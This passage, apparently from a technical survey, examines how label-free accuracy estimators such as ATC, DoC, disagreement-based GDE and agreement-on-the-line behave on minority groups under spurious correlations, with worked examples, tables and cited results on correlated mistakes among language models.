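For model B, $e - b$ is 0.60 − 0.08, or 52 points. With $m = 0.1$ and $r = 0.5$, the estimate is 23.1 points too high, as in the table. As in the previous section's bias formula, the error comes from a change in the mix of groups. It is zero when the target has the source's mix and grows linearly with the target's minority share. A team that checked ATC on targets with roughly the source's mix would therefore find that it worked, whichever model they had.

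### A model in which ATC is always right

Garg and colleagues proved that in one simple setting ATC works under any change in a spurious correlation. Each input has two features. The invariant feature $x_{inv}$ determines the label. It is uniformly distributed between $\gamma$ and $c$ for one class and between $-c$ and $-\gamma$ for the other. The spurious feature $x_{sp}$ is either 1 or −1 and matches the label in a share $p_{sp}$ of source examples, where $p_{sp}$ is above one half. In the target this share can be anything from 0 to 1. The classifier predicts the class from the sign of $w_{inv} x_{inv} + w_{sp} x_{sp}$ and is more confident the further this sum is from zero.

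Under their theorem, ATC's estimate for any such classifier with $w_{inv} > 0$ converges to the true target accuracy as the validation set grows, however strong the spurious correlation is in the target.

The proof compares the classifier's confidence on majority examples with its confidence on mistakes. Let $u$ be the size of the invariant feature, between $\gamma$ and $c$, and suppose $w_{sp}$ is positive, so that the classifier follows the spurious correlation. In the majority group both features favour the true class, so the classifier gets every example right. The score for the true class is $w_{inv}u + w_{sp}$, which is at least $w_{inv}\gamma + w_{sp}$. In the minority group the features conflict, and the score for the true class is $w_{inv}u - w_{sp}$. The classifier is wrong when this score is negative, and its size is then $w_{sp} - w_{inv}u$, which is at most $w_{sp} - w_{inv}\gamma$.

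So every majority example is more confident than every mistake, by at least $2w_{inv}\gamma$ in the weighted sum. If the threshold were high enough to leave a majority example below it, every mistake would be below it too. There would then be more examples below the threshold than mistakes, but ATC chooses the threshold to make these two numbers equal. Only minority examples therefore fall below it, and the share of the minority group below it equals the classifier's error rate on that group ($e = b$ in the worked example). Changing the proportions of the groups changes the predicted and the true error by the same amount.

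The table below applies this to a classifier with $\gamma = 0.1$, $c = 1$, $w_{inv} = 1$ and $w_{sp} = 0.4$. The correlation holds for 95% of source examples, and the classifier gets two thirds of the minority group right. The weighted sum has size at most 0.3 on its mistakes and at least 0.5 on majority examples. ATC's threshold is 0.15.

| Target | True accuracy | AC | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
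| 95% majority (the source) | 98.3% | 71.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Half majority, half minority | 83.3% | 64.0% | 91.3% | 83.3% |
| Minority only | 66.7% | 56.2% | 83.5% | 66.7% |
| Minority only, $x_{inv}$ no larger than 0.5 | 25.0% | 53.1% | 80.4% | 37.5% |

AC and DoC fail because this classifier's confidence does not match its accuracy. Multiplying both weights by the same number, as temperature scaling does, changes the AC and DoC estimates but not the ATC estimate.

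The last row shows a failure case that Garg and colleagues point out. If the invariant feature covers a narrower range in the target than in the source, ATC can overestimate accuracy. The narrower range removes minority examples that the classifier got right, which lowers its accuracy. Some of these examples were right but unconfident, so they no longer offset the confident mistakes in ATC's estimate. The bias begins when the upper limit of this range falls below 0.55. At an upper limit of 0.4, the classifier gets every minority example wrong, while ATC predicts 50% accuracy. For birds, a narrower range would mean that the bird's shape is never very distinct in the target photographs.

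The theorem also needs a lot of validation data when the minority group is small. If the correlation holds for 95% of the source data, the guarantee requires about 3,500 labelled validation examples to hold with 95% confidence, and even then it ensures only that the estimate is within 17 percentage points of the true accuracy. The bound is probably loose, but it depends on the number of minority examples, which would be only about 175 of the 3,500.

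A more serious limit is that the confidence gap between majority examples and mistakes can be tiny. Suppose a classifier relies almost entirely on the spurious feature, with $w_{sp} = 1$ and $w_{inv} = 0.01$. It gets the whole minority group wrong, with confidence of at most 73.09% on those examples and at least 73.13% on every majority example. ATC can still place its threshold in the gap and correctly predict 0% for the minority group, because the toy model has no noise. If random variation in confidence were much larger than this gap, the threshold would cut the same share from each group, and ATC would predict about 95% for the minority group. The proof therefore gives little practical assurance about classifiers that depend heavily on the spurious feature, even though it covers them.

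### Confidence on real minority groups

Trained networks lack the property the theorem relies on. They make some mistakes on majority groups, and many of their mistakes on minority groups are confident.

The most direct measurements come from Jones and colleagues' study of abstaining models, described in the previous section. For each prediction they computed a margin, which is the model's confidence, made negative if the prediction is wrong. Their confidence score rescales the larger class probability, so in a two-class task it ranks predictions in the same order as maximum confidence. They trained models in the standard way on five datasets and plotted the margins for all examples and for the worst group. On every dataset, the worst group's margins were shifted towards negative values, and disproportionately many of its examples were confident and wrong. Measuring confidence by Monte Carlo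 dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, gave similar results.

ATC counts an example as a mistake if its margin is between $-t$ and $t$, whereas the real mistakes are those with a margin below zero. For example, suppose margins follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 2 for the majority group and on −0.25 for a minority group that makes up 10% of the source. The model is right on 97.7% of the majority and 40.1% of the minority, but ATC predicts about 67% for the minority, 27 points too high. Jones and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with one curve shifted relative to the other, on a chest X-ray dataset for detecting fluid around the lung. The spurious attribute is a support device, such as the chest tube used to drain the fluid. A model that relies on the device fails on patients who have the fluid but no device, who may not have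 been treated yet.

One of their theoretical results bears on ATC, although they derived it for a different purpose. They compared each abstaining model with an imaginary reference that makes the same numbers of right and wrong predictions at every cut-off but spreads them over the examples without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group. Their Proposition 3 gives a condition that a model must meet to do at least as well as the reference, provided that its accuracy on the worst group is above 50%:

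$$\frac{f_{o}(0)}{f_{w}(0)} \le \frac{e_{o}}{e_{w}}$$

Here $f_w(0)$ and $f_o(0)$ are the densities of margins at zero in the worst group and in the other groups, which measure how many predictions are borderline, and $e_w$ and $e_o$ are the error rates. When ATC's threshold $t$ is low, the share of a group below it is roughly $2t$ times the group's density at zero. The same inequality then determines whether enough of the worst group falls below the threshold. It requires the worst group to have as large a share of the borderline predictions as it has of the mistakes. If it fails, ATC overestimates worst-group accuracy. Jones and colleagues simulated mixtures of bell curves and found that the inequality rarely holds.

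They also proved that if a model is right less than half the time and its margins are symmetric and follow a bell curve or similar shape, its accuracy falls as its confidence rises. This fits the earlier result on CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy was below 50%. A confidence threshold is therefore unsuitable for that group, since it counts as correct the predictions most likely to be wrong.

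*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) measured confidence on CelebA with a different task, predicting whether a person is old or young. Women were 39.5% of the people labelled old but 55.0% of the model's mistakes on them, and men were 31.6% of the people labelled young but 57.1% of the mistakes. The model was therefore wrong about old women 1.9 times as often as about old men, and about young men 2.9 times as often as about young women. The researchers then ranked the images in each class by the model's confidence and, separately, by the output of a simple classifier trained on the model's errors. The minority gender was more concentrated at the top of the classifier's ranking. Confidence thus gave some information about which group an image belonged to, but less than the classifier, which learned from labelled mistakes.

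In survey data, a model's average confidence can be nearly the same across groups while its accuracy varies. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) trained XGBoost, a decision-tree method, on survey responses and measured overconfidence for groups defined by ethnicity and education. Overconfidence ranged from 1.7 points for the "Asian/Other" group with some college education to 11.6 for Hispanic respondents with a college degree. Across nine of the groups, average confidence stayed between 56.0% and 58.2%, while accuracy varied from 48.2% to 54.8%. DoC subtracts the same source overconfidence for every group, so its errors on the two groups at the extremes would differ by 9.9 points, whatever the source. The researchers chose these groups by demographics, not because a spurious correlation fails in them.

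Results on medical images are more mixed. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) found that all the classifiers it tested, which were built on a pretrained medical image model called MedCLIP, were miscalibrated to some degree. In one dataset, the classifier for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) was overconfident on patients with and without a chest drain, and only marginally better calibrated on those with one. In a second dataset, the classifier for an enlarged heart was about equally calibrated on images from different X-ray machines. The collapsed lung classifier in that dataset was worst calibrated on images from one type of machine, but equally calibrated on men and women. These comparisons split patients by the spurious attribute alone, so each subgroup mixes patients with and without the disease. Confident mistakes on the few patients who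 have a collapsed lung but no drain could therefore be hidden in the average for all patients without a drain.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a legal and technical analysis of systems that withhold uncertain predictions, cites several earlier studies reporting that models are less certain about under-represented groups. Low confidence on a minority group helps the estimators detect a failure, but only if the confidence falls far enough. In the worked example, 48% of model A's minority images are below the threshold, compared with 3.3% of its majority images. ATC's accuracy estimate for the minority group is still 12 points too high, because the model is wrong on 60% of it. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) showed that networks also make confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, such as people of ages, or animals of breeds and species, that were absent from training.

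*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) replaces DoC's single correction with one for each class. It computes the model's overconfidence on the validation examples assigned to each class, then subtracts that value from the confidence of every target prediction of the same class. This keeps common classes from distorting the estimates for rare ones, but it does not separate groups within a class. In the Waterbirds training proportions, a model that uses only the background is right on 98.4% of the images that it labels as landbirds. If it is equally confident on every image, the corrected estimate for a target made up only of waterbirds on land is also 98.4%, although the model gets all of them wrong. A separate correction for that group would need labelled examples of it, which would make the estimate unnecessary.

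## How is agreement between models turned into an estimate, and what do shared mistakes do to it?

Agreement estimators compare a model's predictions with those of other models. They can work well when the models make different mistakes, but they overestimate accuracy on a group where the models make the same ones, which is likely if all of them learned the same spurious correlation.

### Training the same network twice

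The simplest method needs no threshold and no source labels. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained a network twice on the same data with different random seeds, which change the initial weights or the order of the examples. They then ran both copies on unlabelled data and took the share of inputs on which the copies disagreed as an estimate of the test error. The generalization disagreement equality (GDE) is the claim that the two quantities are equal on average over training runs. For independently trained copies $h$ and $h'$,

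$$\mathbb{E}_{h,h'}\big[P(h(x) \neq h'(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{h}\big[P(h(x) \neq y)\big]$$

Two models that each have an error rate of 20% could disagree on none of the inputs, if they make identical mistakes, or on as many as 40%, if they share no mistakes. An earlier paper by Nakkiran and Bansal found that the disagreement rate between networks trained on separate datasets nearly equaled their error rate. Jiang and colleagues expected much less disagreement between copies trained on the same data, but it was only slightly lower. The table shows their averages for an 18-layer network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

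| What differs between the copies | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

When Jiang and colleagues varied settings such as network width and batch size, the test error of copies trained on the same data was typically 1 to 1.3 times their disagreement. Disagreement therefore somewhat underestimated the error, but it followed even small changes in it.

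They also tested GDE under distribution shift, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, GDE held approximately for every shift except photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches and sketches to photographs.

### Why a calibrated ensemble gives GDE

Jiang and colleagues explain GDE using the ensemble of all copies that a training procedure could produce. The ensemble is class-wise calibrated if, among the inputs that a share $q$ of the copies assign to a class, a share $q$ belong to that class. In their proof for two classes, they consider all inputs that a share $q$ of the copies assign to class 0.

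1. Two independent copies disagree on such an input if one predicts class 0 and the other class 1. The probability is $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$.
2. Because the ensemble is calibrated, a share $q$ of these inputs belong to class 0, and a copy gets each of them wrong with probability $1-q$. The other $1-q$ belong to class 1, and a copy gets each of them wrong with probability $q$. The error rate is again $2q(1-q)$.

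For example, if 80% of copies call each of a set of birds a waterbird, two copies disagree on 32% of the set. If 80% of the birds are waterbirds, a copy is also wrong on 32%. Since the equality holds at every $q$, it holds over the whole dataset. Jiang and colleagues show that the equality needs only class-aggregated calibration, a weaker condition that pools the classes instead of treating each separately. They also prove that the gap between average disagreement and average error cannot exceed the ensemble's class-aggregated calibration error.

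GDE can hold even if error and disagreement differ on individual inputs, as long as the differences cancel on average. If a share $r$ of copies classify an input correctly, their error on it is $1-r$ and their disagreement is $2r(1-r)$. Disagreement is higher than error on inputs that most copies get right, and lower on inputs that most copies get wrong. The differences are unlikely to cancel in a minority group, which has more than its share of inputs that most copies get wrong.

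Kirsch and Gal simplified the proof by restating it in terms of predicted accuracy, which is the accuracy the ensemble would have if its probabilities were correct. The average agreement between copies equals this predicted accuracy, so GDE holds when predicted accuracy matches actual accuracy on average. In their example, an input belongs to class A with probability 0.7, but the model gives A a probability of only 0.2. Predictions drawn from the model's probabilities are right 38% of the time (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), but two such predictions agree 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²).

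Agreement between copies is a kind of average confidence and has the same weakness. Kirsch and Gal found that ensembles are less calibrated the more their members disagree, even on data like the training data. The calibration condition is therefore least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when a warning matters most. Checking the condition also requires labels from the target data, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

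Every image in the minority group of waterbirds on land has the label "waterbird". Among the images in this group that 70% of copies call waterbirds, 100% are waterbirds, whereas class-wise calibration requires 70%, so the ensemble cannot be class-wise calibrated on this group unless every copy is always right. Class-aggregated calibration is possible, but it requires the number of images that a share $q$ of copies get right and the number that a share $1-q$ get right to be in the ratio $q$ to $1-q$. The copies' average accuracy on these two sets of images combined is then $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is at least one half. GDE's calibration condition therefore always fails on a two-class group where the copies are right less than half the time.

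### How often the models are wrong together

With two classes, two models disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be their error rates, $D$ their disagreement and $W$ the share of inputs on which both are wrong. Adding the error rates counts each disagreement once and each shared mistake twice, so

$$\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} = \frac{D}{2} + W$$

Unlabelled data supply $D$ but not $W$. Using $D$ as the estimate of average error assumes that $W = D/2$. If the models have the same error rate, this means that each repeats exactly half of the other's mistakes. (With more classes, two models can also disagree when both are wrong. The average error is then $D/2$ plus the share of inputs where they give the same wrong answer, plus half the share where they give different wrong answers.)

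Suppose that two models are each right on 40% of a minority group. Their agreement depends entirely on how far their mistakes overlap.

| Overlap of the mistakes | Both wrong | Disagreement | Agreement, the GDE estimate of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As small as possible | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Half of each model's mistakes | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Independent mistakes | 36% | 48% | 52% |
| Identical mistakes | 60% | 0% | 100% |

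The estimate is right only in the second row, where the models make the same mistakes less often than they would by chance. Independently trained copies cannot do this on average. If a share $r$ of copies are right on an input, two copies are both wrong on it with probability $(1-r)^2$. The average of this over the group is at least the square of the average error. For copies with average accuracy $A$, the expected agreement is therefore at least $A^2 + (1-A)^2$, and

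$$\text{expected agreement} - A \;\ge\; (1-A)(1-2A)$$

When $A$ is below one half, the right-hand side is positive, so GDE overestimates accuracy. At 40% accuracy, the estimate is at least 12 points too high. Sagawa and colleagues trained a heavily regularised Waterbirds model that had 21.3% accuracy on its worst group. If copies of it had the same accuracy on average, they would agree on at least 66% of that group, so GDE would overestimate their accuracy by at least 45 points.

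### Why agreement cannot tell 40% from 60%

With two classes, flipping the label of every image in a group would change a model's accuracy from $A$ to $1-A$ without changing the models' predictions or their agreement. We therefore cannot tell from agreement whether a model's accuracy is 40% or 60%.

Assuming independent errors doesn't remove the ambiguity. If two models have the same accuracy $A$ and make independent mistakes, their agreement is $A^2 + (1-A)^2$, and solving for $A$ gives

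$$A = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{2\,\text{Agr} - 1}}{2}$$

An agreement of 52% gives an accuracy of either 60% or 40%. Adding more models doesn't help, because swapping the true labels would turn 60% accuracy into 40% without changing any predictions. An older method by Jaffe and colleagues estimates accuracy from the covariance of several classifiers' predictions. It avoids the ambiguity by assuming that the classifiers do better than random, so if they are right on 40% of a minority group, it estimates 60%.

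The ambiguity is less serious with many classes. If there are ten classes and mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong ones, the two possible accuracies lie equally far above and below 10%, so only a model worse than chance can be mistaken for a better one. However, Waterbirds and the usual CelebA task each have only two classes.

### Agreement-on-the-line

A more accurate method uses agreement to learn how accuracy changes between source and target. Miller and colleagues found that, for many shifts, models' target accuracies lie close to a straight line when plotted against their source accuracies. Fitting this line requires target labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that pairs of networks often fall on nearly the same line when their target agreement is plotted against their source agreement, and agreement can be measured without labels.

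The lines are straight on the probit scale, which replaces a share $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve to its left. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 15.9% becomes −1. The scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. With $S$ for source and $T$ for target,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_T(h)) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_S(h)) + b$$
$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_T(h,h')) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_S(h,h')) + b$$

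Baek and colleagues describe three properties:

- When source and target accuracy have a strong linear relationship (R² of at least 0.95), source and target agreement do too.
- When both relationships are strong, the two lines have almost the same slope $a$ and intercept $b$.
- When the relationship for accuracy is weak (R² of at most 0.75), the relationship for agreement is also weak.

They studied more than 20 shifts and hundreds of networks. The table shows some of their fits. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newly collected versions of CIFAR-10. Camelyon17 contains images of cancer tissue, and iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras.

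| Shift | Accuracy: slope, intercept | R² | Agreement: slope, intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.999 | 0.857, −0.205 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.995 | 0.870, −0.239 | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 |
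| iWildCam | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.424 |

Baek and colleagues compared the slopes of the accuracy and agreement lines on shifts with strong fits, and found a statistically significant difference only on CIFAR-10.2. GDE cannot explain why the slopes match elsewhere, because it concerns copies of one architecture, whereas these pairs include different architectures and their agreement does not equal their accuracy. Random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other non-neural models often had linear relationships too, but their accuracy and agreement lines did not coincide.

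### ALine-S and ALine-D

Baek and colleagues turned the finding into two estimators. ALine-S, the simpler one, works as follows.

1. Take a set of models, and measure each pair's agreement on source validation data and on unlabelled target data.
2. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a line, which gives $a$ and $b$.
3. Measure a model's source accuracy with the source labels, and convert it to the probit scale.
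4. Multiply by $a$, add $b$ and convert back to a share.

For example, a model with 60% source accuracy has a probit value of 0.253. The FMoW agreement line maps this to 0.954 × 0.253 − 0.121 = 0.121, which corresponds to 54.8%. The accuracy line would give 53.1%, so the small difference between the lines raises the estimate by 1.7 points.

ALine-S uses a model's target predictions only to help draw the line. ALine-D also uses the model's own agreement with each of the others. Averaging the accuracy equation over two models and subtracting the agreement equation removes $b$ and leaves

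$$\frac{z_T(h) + z_T(h')}{2} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_T) + a\left(\frac{z_S(h) + z_S(h')}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_S)\right)$$

where $z$ is accuracy on the probit scale. Everything on the right is measurable without target labels, once the fitted line has supplied $a$. Each pair gives one equation, so $n$ models give $n(n-1)/2$ equations in $n$ unknown target accuracies. ALine-D solves them by least squares and needs at least three models for a unique solution.

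Suppose two models each have 90% source accuracy, 92% source agreement and 80% target agreement, and the slope is 0.8. The formula predicts an average target accuracy of about 77%, which is below the 80% agreement because the models agreed more often than they were right on the source. Like DoC's correction, which carries over the source's overconfidence, this one is based on the source and misses whatever is new in the target. If the same two models agreed on 90% of a minority group, the formula would predict 88% accuracy, even if each was right on only 40% of the group.

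The next table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points. For the confidence methods, Baek and colleagues reported whichever result was better, with or without temperature scaling.

| Shift | Agreement alone | AC | DoC | ATC | ALine-S | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 5.98 | 4.51 | 3.87 | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 5.42 | 8.23 | 7.64 | 4.35 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 3.47 | 4.47 | 3.93 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.45 |
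| FMoW | 8.99 | 2.89 | 2.60 | 1.53 | 1.44 | 1.30 |
| Camelyon17 | 6.79 | 13.30 | 13.57 | 11.93 | 8.31 | 5.47 |
| iWildCam | 7.35 | 4.46 | 5.02 | 12.12 | 6.01 | 4.95 |

ALine-D usually gave the most accurate estimates, though average confidence was slightly better on iWildCam, and ATC was better on a recollected version of ImageNet (an error of 1.14 points against 2.06). Baek and colleagues found that ATC's estimates were often inaccurate for models with low target accuracy, whereas ALine's were about as accurate for these as for better models. A developer with only one network can use copies saved during its training as the set of models. With these, ALine-D's error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on the recollected ImageNet.

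Agreement-on-the-line also has a check that the other estimators lack, because a developer can plot source against target agreement without target labels and see whether the points lie on a line. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam they do not, and the estimates are in fact less reliable there. The R² limits in the three properties only sort Baek and colleagues' examples, and the match between the agreement and accuracy lines improves gradually as R² rises.

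### A straight line can point the wrong way

Label swapping shows what the check can miss. On the probit scale, $\Phi^{-1}(1-A) = -\Phi^{-1}(A)$. If we swap every label in a two-class target, the agreement line stays the same, while the accuracy line becomes

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_T) = -a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_S) - b$$

This is the old line reflected about 50%. It is just as straight, so R² is unchanged and the check gives the same result. In an invented example, the agreement line has slope 0.5 and intercept 0 and matches the accuracy line under the original labels.

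| Source accuracy | ALine-S estimate | True target accuracy, original labels | True target accuracy, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 74% | 26% |
| 95% | 79% | 79% | 21% |
| 97% | 83% | 83% | 17% |

With the swapped labels, ALine-S is wrong by up to 65 points and ranks the three models in reverse order. The linearity check tests whether agreement is linear, but the estimate also depends on the agreement line matching the accuracy line, which only target labels can confirm.

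Nobody swaps the labels of a real minority group, but a group on which every model is right less than half the time puts the estimator in a similar position. If two models have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on the group and make independent mistakes, their agreement is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

which is above 50% when both accuracies are below it. Mistakes that overlap more than independent ones raise it further. If the target consists of this group alone, every agreement is then positive on the probit scale. An agreement line that fits them well stays positive over the range of source agreements, so ALine-S predicts more than 50% for any model whose source accuracy falls in that range. ALine-D can go lower because of its source correction, but it still gives the same answer for both sets of labels.

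### Models that share features share mistakes

In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) studied why some pairs of networks make more of the same mistakes than others. They trained 20 networks on random subsets of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and extracted the main directions of variation in each network's last layer. They grouped directions that were strongly correlated across networks into 680 clusters and treated each cluster as a feature. Among pairs of networks that shared more features, the smallest overlap in mistakes was higher. Features that appeared in more images were also learned by more networks. This could plausibly lead networks to fail together on a minority group, since the background matches the bird in 95% of Waterbirds training images.

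Their theory divides a two-class dataset into dominant data, which have a few common features, and rare data, which have many uncommon ones. A model classifies an input correctly if it has learned at least one of the input's features, and otherwise guesses. When two models both guess on an input, they usually make the same guess if they have learned some of the same features, and the simulations set the probability of this at 90%. Formulas derived from these assumptions give agreement close to accuracy for many settings, without assuming calibration.

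The closeness depends on averaging over the two kinds of data. With Jiang, Baek and Kolter's starting values, in which 70% of the data are dominant, splitting the formulas by kind of data gives these results:

| | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 84.5% | 88.3% |
| Dominant data | 95.8% | 92.3% |
| Rare data | 57.9% | 79.0% |

Agreement is less than 4 points too high overall, but 21 points too high on the rare data. The problem may be even worse for a spurious correlation than in this model. Here, a classifier without a useful feature guesses, so its accuracy never falls below 50%, whereas a misleading background can push accuracy well below that.

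Jiang, Baek and Kolter tested on CIFAR-10 the prediction that merging the ten classes into two, three or five larger ones would leave the gap between agreement and accuracy roughly unchanged. The gap stayed at 4 to 5 points. With two classes, average accuracy was 80% and agreement was 85%. By the identity above, two networks were both wrong on about 12.5% of images, so each repeated about five eighths of the other's mistakes, compared with the half that would make agreement equal accuracy.

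For the second test, they sorted the images by how blue they were and treated each fifth as a separate dataset. Changing the mix of features should change the gap between agreement and accuracy, and the gap ranged from 5 points to 10, in a fifth with 59% accuracy and 69% agreement. The fifths were not chosen to mislead the networks, and no spurious correlation was reversed between training and testing, but sorting by colour still changed how well agreement tracked accuracy.

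### Fine-tuned models need to differ in the right way

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, and train it briefly on their own task. Copies made this way start from the same weights, so they may keep the same mistakes. For the accuracy and agreement lines to match, agreement must fall when accuracy falls on the target data, but copies that keep the same mistakes continue to agree.

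*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making the copies differ: random initial weights for the new final layer, a different order of training examples, and different random subsets of the data. It trained only the final layer of CLIP, an image model, but fine-tuned the language models in full. In both cases, random initial weights reliably made the agreement and accuracy lines match. With the other two methods, target agreement stayed close to source agreement, as it would without a shift.

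The table shows ALine-D's error as a percentage of the true value, so an error of 10% on a true accuracy of 60% is 6 percentage points.

| Shift | Random final layer | Different order | Different subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 14.64% | 37.01% | 35.85% |
| Wikipedia questions to Amazon reviews | 6.34% | 10.30% | 16.21% |
| Wikipedia questions to Reddit posts | 3.48% | 9.59% | 13.94% |
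| Sentence pairs, MNLI to SNLI | 11.70% | 15.40% | 15.50% |

Combining language models from different families, such as GPT, OPT and Llama, also made the lines match, and ALine-S then had a relative error of 2.10% on SNLI. Using agreement alone as the estimate worked badly on some image tasks. On FMoW satellite images, its average error was 141% of the true accuracy, compared with 7.29% for ALine-S. These results exclude shifts where agreement was not clearly linear (R² of 0.95 or less). *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* cautions against using agreement as the only signal.

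A random final layer gives copies different predictions, but it does not guarantee that they differ in how they use the spurious attribute. If background is much easier to read from the pretrained representation than shape, every new layer may use background. Another approach, described in a later section, is to train a second model to disagree with the first.

### When better source accuracy means worse target accuracy

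The accuracy line itself can slope downwards. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found this in *Accuracy on the wrong line* when models memorised wrong labels and the data contained features irrelevant to the task.

Their first experiment used handwritten digits, with a label for whether each digit was below 5 and a colour correlated with the label. They changed some labels at random and trained small networks until they fitted every training example. The target data had correct labels and a weaker colour correlation. When few labels were wrong, networks with higher source accuracy also had higher target accuracy, but when many were wrong, networks with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy.

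The test was repeated with more than 400 models on satellite images in which region was correlated with the label. Without label noise, the accuracy relationship was positive. When half of the labels were subject to noise, it was negative among models that fitted the training set perfectly, and positive but weaker among models that stopped short of fitting the noise. The spurious correlation alone therefore did not reverse the line in these experiments.

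The explanation is that a model cannot use the genuine feature to memorise a wrong label, so it has to put weight on irrelevant features. Sanyal and colleagues prove a result for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and predict from the sign of the sum. The shift changes only the irrelevant features. Three conditions together make errors likely:

- The classifier gives weight to $k$ irrelevant features, each with a weight between $\tau$ and $M$ in size.
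- The shift moves these features, on average, against the weights. The average movement, weighted by the size of the weights, is at least $\gamma$.
- The classifier's scores on the source are small enough for the shift to overturn, at most $C \le \tau\gamma k$.

If each feature's movement also varies independently, with spread at most $\sigma$, the probability that the shift overturns a positive prediction is at least

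$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}\right)$$

For example, if every irrelevant weight has size 0.1, with $\gamma = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 2$, the bound is 22% for 50 irrelevant features and 99% for 100. In simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy, because the classifiers used more irrelevant features and gave them more weight. A relaxed version of the theorem requires only some of the predictions to have small scores.

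A developer choosing among such models by source accuracy would choose badly. A downward-sloping agreement line would reveal the problem, but the label-swapping example shows that agreement can rise along a straight line while accuracy falls. Baek and colleagues noted earlier reports of negative relationships and left them for future work.

### Shared mistakes in language models

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that even separately developed models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of language models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Pairs from the same family often had high rates. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, and they chose the same answer on 99.87% of those. More accurate pairs also tended to share more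 errors, so adding stronger models to a comparison does not necessarily provide independent evidence.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models can also be confident in their shared mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers to a set of difficult science questions, and each was highly consistent in those answers. That comparison covered only 46 questions, and at least one of its tests against chance was not statistically significant.

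*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how much of language models' error their disagreement fails to reveal. Six models simulated survey respondents in 12 countries. Zerhoudi compared their answers to 60 questions with real survey results, then split each model's error into a part shared by all six and a part specific to that model. The shared part made up 58% of the error variance. Disagreement cannot reveal this part, because adding the same error to all six estimates leaves the differences between them unchanged.

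Disagreement between models predicted errors in the difference between two countries better than errors in a single country's answers. Zerhoudi found that an unacceptably inaccurate estimate had more disagreement than an acceptable one 87% of the time for differences and 71% of the time for single countries, where 50% is chance. Disagreement worked better for differences because 65% of the shared error was the same in every country and cancelled in the subtraction. Zerhoudi also used real answers from seven countries to estimate this constant error and remove it from the estimates for the other five. This cut their average error from 19.4 to 12.9 points but did not change how much the models disagreed.

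A developer could similarly compare a model's estimated accuracy on two groups instead of trusting either estimate. Subtracting one estimate from the other would remove any error that affects both groups equally, but not the effect of a spurious correlation, which helps the models on the majority group and misleads them on the minority group. In Zerhoudi's data, the corresponding error, which all the models shared but which varied by country, was 21% of the total variance.

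## How well have these estimators done on real minority groups?

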